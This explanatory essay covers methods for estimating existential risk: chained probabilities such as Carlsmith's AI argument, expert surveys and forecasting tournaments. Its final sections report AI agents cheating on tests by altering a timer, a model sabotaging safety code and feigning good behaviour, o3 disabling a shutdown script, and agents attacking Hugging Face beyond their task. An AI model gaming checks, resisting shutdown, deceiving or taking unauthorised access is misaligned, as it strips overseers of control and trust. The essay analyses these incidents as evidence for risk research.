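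Suppose that drugs and quarantine each cut the chance of spread a hundredfold, but only when someone notices the exposure. If workers notice every exposure, the two together divide the risk by 10,000. If they miss one in ten, the remaining risk is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

of what it was, which is only a tenfold reduction.

Fouchier was right that an average over all kinds of laboratories and microbes is a poor guide to one unusually careful laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed better containment as one reason their estimate might be too high. But a few thousand laboratory-years of records can't support a figure of one in 33 billion years. That figure is also far smaller than any plausible chance of a mistake in the argument. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is easier to defend for a typical laboratory, and the risk at Erasmus MC was probably below it. The government lifted its funding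 pause in December 2017, after setting up a system for reviewing such experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

Neither side estimated the risk of extinction. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. That comes to 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, but their paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion.

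### Six steps to losing control of AI

The influenza estimate at least began with a count of infections. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had no such count for any of the six steps in his argument about advanced AI, which he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He gave his own credence in each step, assuming the earlier ones, with a deadline of 2070:

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
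|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
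| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The two credences of 40% lower it most. For the first, he was unsure how hard it would be to make a system behave well in the situations it would meet, and he expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment. For the second, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering all of humanity. Damage on that scale might also lead to recalls, new laws or international bans.

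Small disagreements about each step add up. If every credence is 10 percentage points lower, the product is

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6%

and if every credence is 10 points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it is

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%

Two people who disagree only slightly on each premise can differ eightfold on the conclusion, because the probabilities are multiplied. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

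In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note which premises he had changed his mind about. It can't have been the first alone, because even complete certainty that people will be able to build such systems raises the product only to 7.9%. Treating the second premise as certain too raises it to 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is closer to what a government needs when deciding whether to allow such systems.

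Carlsmith's 5% includes outcomes that people might survive, because his fifth premise concerns disempowerment rather than extinction. He says AI systems could take power by causing extinction, but could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful services. His sixth premise is largely a value judgement that the future would be much worse if people lost control of it. To estimate extinction risk, an analyst would have to replace that premise's probability with the chance that disempowerment kills everyone. If that chance were one half, the 5.4% would become 2.7%.

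### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and although a single result can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, the 50% estimates were suspicious because a candidate who had survived the first four stages would have been a strong favourite to survive the fifth.

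Carlsmith discusses three ways the fallacy might affect his own estimate. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate the probability of the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step conclusion more than about 35%, or a twenty-step one more than about 12%, however good the evidence. Lastly, the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

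As a check on the first two, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to his original figure. He also restated the premises to describe things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admits that these checks are weak, because he already knew what he thought about the six-premise version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

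His better reply is that using fewer steps can hide the problem instead of solving it. If a disaster requires six things to happen, someone who estimates its probability in one go may overlook several of them. The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A pessimist could list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of survival is only 11%. The number of steps should depend on how the disaster would happen, and repeating the estimate with the steps grouped differently is a useful check. If the two answers are far apart, at least one set of probabilities is wrong.

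Carlsmith accepts that his chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these. He also excludes disasters in which AI helps the wrong people gain power, or in which a system does great harm without seeking power. He therefore calls the estimate a lower bound, which holds only if his six credences are not too high. Lipsitch and Inglesby likewise left theft and deliberate release out of their calculation and said somebody should estimate them separately.

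### Multiplying ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith's six exact-looking percentages also don't show how unsure he was about each one. An analyst can instead give each factor a range of values, some more likely than others. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of answers.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied this method to the question of why nobody has found alien civilisations. In their simple example, nine things must all happen for a star to produce a civilisation, and each has a 10% chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and would almost certainly not be empty. But if the nine chances are unknown, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, there is about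 a 21% chance that the galaxy has no civilisations. The average is still 100 because some combinations of chances produce thousands of civilisations, but a few very low chances are enough to make them extremely rare.

For a single disaster, using ranges instead of single numbers does not change the estimate if the uncertainties are independent and each number is the average of its range, because the product of those averages is already the right credence. The galaxy example is different because it concerns the probability that something happens at none of 100 billion stars.

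Ranges matter more for a single disaster when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all of Carlsmith's premises deserve the lower figures above or that all of them deserve the higher ones. Multiplying the midpoints gives 5.0%, but the person's credence should be the average of 1.6% and 12.7%, or about 7.1%. The uncertainties are probably linked here, because if AI systems are hard to control, a failure is also hard to contain. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges and found that it narrowed the spread of his answers, but noted that the method missed some of these correlations.

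### What recent AI risk models quantify

Analysts have since built more detailed models of particular dangers from AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often people attempt something harmful by the chance that every step succeeds and by the damage that results. They tested this on cyberattacks. If 100 criminal groups each made five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would change each factor. They use ranges and Monte Carlo simulation throughout.

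Most other published work covers less of the chain. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring what systems can do. A high score on a hacking test may be an input to a risk model, but it isn't a probability of harm. They also found that quantitative studies tended to neglect dependence between steps, the same fault that Lipsitch and Inglesby found in Fouchier's calculation. To model this dependence, they recommend either Bayesian networks or copulas, functions that link uncertain quantities so that a simulation can draw high values of them together.

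Most of these models estimate harms far smaller than extinction. One reason is that they are meant to help companies and regulators compare a system's risk with an agreed limit, as aviation regulators do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Annual damage in dollars suits that purpose. Another reason is that evidence is scarce. Murray and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because AI is already adding to that risk and the damage is fairly easy to measure, but even there they had little data on harm directly traceable to AI.

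Jackson and colleagues intend the method to work for loss of control too, where the steps are much harder to list. Their 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, covers only part of that risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offers no complete model of any of them. Extending a model of cyberattacks to extinction would require adding steps such as the lasting failure of food supplies and the death of every surviving group, and no record of past attacks contains either.

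## Asking experts and forecasters

When no record covers a step in a chain, someone has to judge how likely that step is. Carlsmith judged all six of his steps himself. Researchers who don't want to depend on one person's judgment can question several specialists and combine their answers by set rules, which is called expert elicitation.

Published estimates depend heavily on opinion. Beard and colleagues examined 66 sources on the probability of existential hazards and found that 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Some estimates came from a single well-known person. The economist Nicholas Stern, for instance, needed a probability of human extinction to work out how much weight to give future generations, and Beard and colleagues list his figure among those offered without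 clear reasoning.

### How judgement becomes a number

The simplest method is a survey, in which researchers ask many people the same question and report the median or mean answer. Combining answers helps if people make independent mistakes, because overestimates offset underestimates. It doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, however many people answer. Specialists in a small field are likely to share some mistakes, since they read the same papers and often fill in the questionnaire at the same conference.

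When a question has several steps, the result can also depend on whether the median is taken before or after the steps are combined. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that people build a device and the chance that it then kills everyone. One says 90% and 10%, another 50% and 1%, and the third 10% and 20%. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives extinction risks of 9%, 0.5% and 2%, with a median of 2%. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions, 50% and 10%, gives 5%.

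The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without knowing who said what. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, asks people with extreme answers to justify them, and invites everyone to answer again. The answers usually move closer together, though some people may move only to avoid holding up agreement. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The 1964 RAND study used the Delphi method, and most of its forecasts failed.

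In the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), participants study the question, argue about it directly, and then submit final estimates in private. The organisers average these estimates instead of seeking a consensus. Discussion can reveal that two people gave different numbers only because they understood the question differently. It can also push people towards extreme positions, particularly if they already belong to rival camps.

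The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. Experts answer each question with a low, a middle and a high value, and the true value should fall below these 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, about one true value should lie below the expert's low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. An expert whose range misses the true value on eight of the 20 questions is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight. Several studies have found that this weighting gives better predictions than a simple average.

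A forecasting tournament tests people on real events over months or years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 volunteers about world affairs and found that some forecast well whatever the subject. The best, whom the project called superforecasters, outperformed specialists and professional intelligence analysts, but their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than 12 months ahead.

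The interviewer's skill matters too. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many rejected the idea outright. He pointed out that other natural events could be that deadly, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them imagine what properties it would need. By the end only one still thought it impossible, now on the grounds that public health authorities would always respond well enough. None would let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

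### Why nobody can be scored on extinction

Tournaments usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Over many questions, people do best by reporting what they really believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 6% chance will expect a worse score from saying either 1% or 20%.

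Scoring forecasters on accuracy doesn't encourage honest answers about extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 6% will score 0.0036, where lower is better. If humanity is gone, nobody will work out the scores, so forecasters do best by saying zero, whatever they believe. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, have the same problem as the bets Fermi joked about before the Trinity test, because nobody could collect winnings after extinction. When the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on human extinction, it had to ask users to answer in good faith. One proposal is to trade something that would be useful in a disaster, such as places in a shelter, but that only helps with disasters that shelters can withstand.

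Researchers therefore have to infer skill indirectly. They can test people on nearer-term questions, as Cooke's method and ordinary tournaments do, but nobody knows how well success on those carries over to estimating extinction risk. They can also ask experts the same question again years later and trust those who give the same answer. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did this for sea-level rise, asking two years apart. But an expert who changed their answer may have been guessing or may have learned something.

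Another substitute is to ask each participant to predict the others' answers. Researchers can score these predictions immediately, but participants score well by understanding the group, and the group may be wrong.

### A tournament on the end of the world

The most thorough attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) summarises the results. The tournament involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts on the nearer-term questions, for predicting one another's answers on the longer-term ones, and for writing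 persuasive explanations.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" in the tournament meant a world population below 5,000. The figures therefore slightly overstate the forecast chance that everyone dies.

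The two groups' estimates differed by only about a factor of two for catastrophe, but by a factor of six for extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, the question that people tend to neglect.

Months of argument did little to narrow the participants' disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and had little fear of embarrassment over a date as distant as 2100. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

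Participants argued in written comment threads, which may have made it harder to settle their disagreements. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A fair test of whether argument can settle such questions would need better discussions.

People who gave a high probability for one kind of disaster also tended to give high probabilities for the others. This might reflect temperament, since an engineered virus and a hostile AI system have little in common. But it could also reflect sound reasoning, because anyone who thinks humanity is hard to wipe out has a good reason to give a low probability for every cause.

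### The first results

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

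This favours the experts, but less than it seems to, because the four results all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI systems and are therefore closer to one surprise than four. They also concern what people can build, which is only the first factor in the risk. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

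The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

So far, the correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 has been close to zero. Near-term accuracy therefore hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. More questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute planned a panel to follow experts' predictions of AI progress over several years. Those will give a better measure of forecasting skill, but they won't test anyone's forecasts of extinction.

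### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the institute held a smaller, more intensive discussion, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

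Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people, or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap from a factor of 250 to about 170, but some of the change was unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

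Lack of effort is not a good explanation this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31 hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. A crux can move people less than one might expect. The report gives the example of someone at 25% who thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

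0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

so they can't expect in advance to end up either more or less worried. Two people will move closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is or about what it would mean.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI, or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would move them in a way theory had not. Worried participants said they would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But going by the participants' own numbers, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, narrowing it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

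Sceptics and worried participants both expected the technology to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, worried participants gave a median date of 2045 and sceptics gave 2450. When asked about the next thousand years and a set of outcomes that included lasting misery and a halving of the population, worried participants gave a median probability of 40% and sceptics gave 30%. The two groups therefore differed largely over timing and how hard it is to kill everyone, rather than over whether AI is dangerous.

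### Why the answers spread so widely

Some of the spread in estimates comes from asking different questions. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Like Carlsmith's 5%, this median includes disempowerment that people might survive, so it is not a probability of extinction alone. Astral Codex Ten mixes different outcomes when it compares the tournament's extinction figures with Ord's 16% estimate, which was for existential catastrophe.

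*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, used a much lower threshold than extinction. It surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. On Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold. The study is about priorities for the next five years, and nobody can derive a probability of extinction from it.

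**The scale offered to respondents can greatly change their estimates.** In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. One of the institute's employees expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but gave this as an opinion rather than a test result. Even a tenfold shift would exceed the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

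Some questionnaires don't let respondents give a very small probability. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had respondents choose probabilities in steps of 1%, so anyone who thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Kestin and Soares offered "under 5%" as the lowest choice and counted it as 2.5% when calculating averages.

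Most people also have little practice with tiny probabilities. Someone who forecasts elections or project deadlines learns the difference between 30% and 60%, but gets no feedback on the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. They may use both to mean "very unlikely", even though the first is an extinction risk 100 times higher than the second.

Results depend on who answers. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about what would happen if people built machines that could do most human jobs. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (response rate 65%), 18% at a conference on the philosophy of AI (49%), 8% among the most cited AI researchers (29%) and 6% among members of a Greek AI association (10%). Most respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised.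 In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were not a random sample of their professions, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, since people may join a movement because they have looked into the risk.

Kestin and Soares's own survey is an extreme case. Nate Soares spent about an hour at Harvard giving a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and answering questions. Among the 89 people who responded both before and after the event, the median estimate of the same outcome that Grace's team had asked about rose from about 50% to about 70%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of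 the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Opinions that change this much in an evening are not firmly held, though ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes opinions more stable.

Even well-informed people who answer the same question disagree for deeper reasons. In the 2023 discussions, sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. A better questionnaire won't remove these disagreements about reference classes and how often arguments fail.

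Experts disagreed in a similar way in the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom quote his result on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

When opinions divide like this, a single average can mislead. The 2023 survey's mean was more than three times its median because a minority gave very high answers. Ten invented answers show how this happens:

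0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 76%

The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.2%, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of it. If the person who said 76% had said 20%, the mean would fall to 10.6% but the median would stay at 5%. Very low answers can't offset the high ones because an estimate can't be below zero.

The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean is the right credence for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 76% adds a lot to the overall risk. Few people would trust every respondent equally, but the choice between median and mean should depend on how likely they think each respondent is to be correct.

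### Ten methods compared

Beard and colleagues rated ten ways of estimating existential risk on a scale from very low to high. Their four criteria were rigour, how well the method handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to a small research group, and how useful the results are for policy and communication. They describe the ratings as informal.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
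|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
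| Weighted opinions, as in Cooke's method | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, as in Delphi and IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Cooke's method has a good record elsewhere but does poorly here because of the missing feedback. Beard and colleagues thought researchers should use structured discussion much more, especially for AI, where simple surveys were the norm. Researchers have since partly followed that recommendation, in the 2022 tournament and the 2026 Delphi study. Both drew out more reasoning than a survey could, but the tournament suggests that structured discussion resolves less disagreement than its supporters might have hoped.

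In an earlier comparison of methods, from 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel put more effort into helping each person think. In one method, an assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two figures need not add up to 100%. For example, the assessor might decide that evidence that humans adapt well gives 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving. The other 60% stays uncommitted, so on that evidence alone the chance of survival could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The assessor then combines the pieces of evidence by a fixed rule, and other people can dispute any piece. Tonn and Stiefel also recommended showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blur approaches that are valuable because they differ.

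The risk analyst Seth Baum replied to Beard and colleagues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), arguing that the probability of an existential catastrophe can't be separated from the severity of the events that might cause one. He also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, which fits most of the table. The method with the best ratings apart from accessibility is adapting a large existing model, as climate scientists and epidemiologists can. For an unbuilt technology, there is usually no such model to adapt.

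## What working precursors add to a theoretical estimate of AI risk

Nobody has built an AI system that could take power from humanity, but companies have built many weaker ones. The most relevant are agents, which carry out long tasks by writing and running programs, reading the results and choosing the next step. Researchers can observe how these precursors behave.

The rule that Freitas-Groff suggested for weighing arguments is Bayes' theorem written in odds, and it works for such observations too:

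odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | danger is real) ÷ P(evidence | danger is not real)

A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the evidence is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. If the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 5.9%.

People who agree about what the agents did can still disagree about this ratio. Suppose some agents cheat on a test. One person thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if advanced AI is dangerous and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 3. Another accepts the 90% but thinks harmless agents would also cheat 75% of the time because the test was carelessly designed, so the ratio is 1.2. The first person's figures also commit them to a larger drop if the agents had not cheated. Their estimate should then have fallen from 5% to 0.7%,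 and the second person's from 5% to only 2.1%.

How much the evidence changes the estimate also depends on which step of the argument it supports. Tripling the odds of Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to only 8.6%.

### What the early theory claimed

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still cause harm. Whatever a system is meant to achieve, it can usually achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources. Omohundro therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own design. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a system that consumes the Earth to build more computers to help it prove a mathematical theorem.

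Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". That condition makes the claim hard to test, because if an agent doesn't seek resources, a defender of the theory can reply that its designers counteracted the drive.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A very intelligent system therefore need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes resources, better reasoning and better technology among these intermediate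 goals.

Neither thesis implies anything about which final goals a real system will have. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that he supposes only that someone could give a system stable final goals that override everything else. Reasoning about ideal agents can't settle whether training actually produces such goals.

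The theory therefore also needs the claim that designers may fail to give a system the goal they intended. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces. A milder version happened when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

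Critics disputed the theory from the start. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. People also fit the theory poorly, since they are intelligent but rarely pursue one stable goal above all others. These objections weaken the claim that every advanced system would be dangerous, but one dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

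### Experiments and incidents since 2025

In May 2025 the newsletter Transformer reported that new evidence had shown that misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its designers did not intend, is possible. It said it was unclear whether harm would follow.

Much of the evidence concerns cheating. In 2025 METR found that leading models tried to cheat in 1 to 2% of their attempts at its tasks. OpenAI's o3 model cheated 43 times as often on tasks where it could see how its work would be scored, and in one case it altered the timer that measured its program's speed. As the theory predicted, the models in these cases pursued the measured goal instead of the intended one. But developers reward models for passing tests during training, and cheating is a way to pass, so this behavior can be explained without a goal that lasts beyond the task.

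Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged code meant for safety research in 12% of tests, and in half of its answers to questions about its goals it reasoned about appearing well behaved. The early theory would predict this kind of deception from a system with unintended goals. However, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This result fits better with a rival explanation, which is that the model had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be dishonest in other ways, and permission to cheat broke the association. A system that deceived people to serve its final goal would have had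 the same reason to do so with or without permission to cheat.

The theory also predicted resistance to interference, since a switched-off system can't finish its task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that o3 sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. It did so much less often when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation is that the original instructions were ambiguous and training had favoured finishing the task. That would still be close to what Omohundro described, a tendency that comes from the task itself and weakens when people counteract it.

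A much larger incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some joined in even though they recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

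The theory predicted that agents would take access they hadn't been given if it helped with their task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Others blame the system around the agents. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which refers to failures that people should expect in any complex, tightly connected system. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and objects to accounts that describe the agents as "giddy with excitement". A critic interviewed in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* argued that agents don't really understand instructions such as a ban on stealing credentials.

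Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did so. Some recognised they were going out of bounds, so lack of understanding is a weak explanation for their behaviour. Even so, the agents' apparent aim was to pass a test, which is very different from seeking lasting power. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a secondary summary of a METR report from earlier in 2026, says that agents showed no apparent motivation to pursue long-term power. METR treats the question of motives as open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants investigators to find out what drove such behaviour and how training produced it.

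A mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a drive for resources. Anthropic's Claude broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. It had been told it had no internet access and given no limits on which systems it could enter, so it treated the ones it found as part of the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* still classes this as unauthorised resource acquisition, a label that fits the behaviour but doesn't identify its cause. The paper adds that Claude continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

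Counting incidents separately exaggerates the evidence if they share a cause. Suppose someone thinks each of four incidents is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. If the incidents are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 5 and raise an estimate from 5% to 21%. If all four follow from the same habit of rewarding agents for passing tests, the last three add almost nothing, and the estimate should rise only to about 7%. The right estimate is probably in between, because companies use similar training methods but do not make identical systems.

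### Near-certain doom or normal technology

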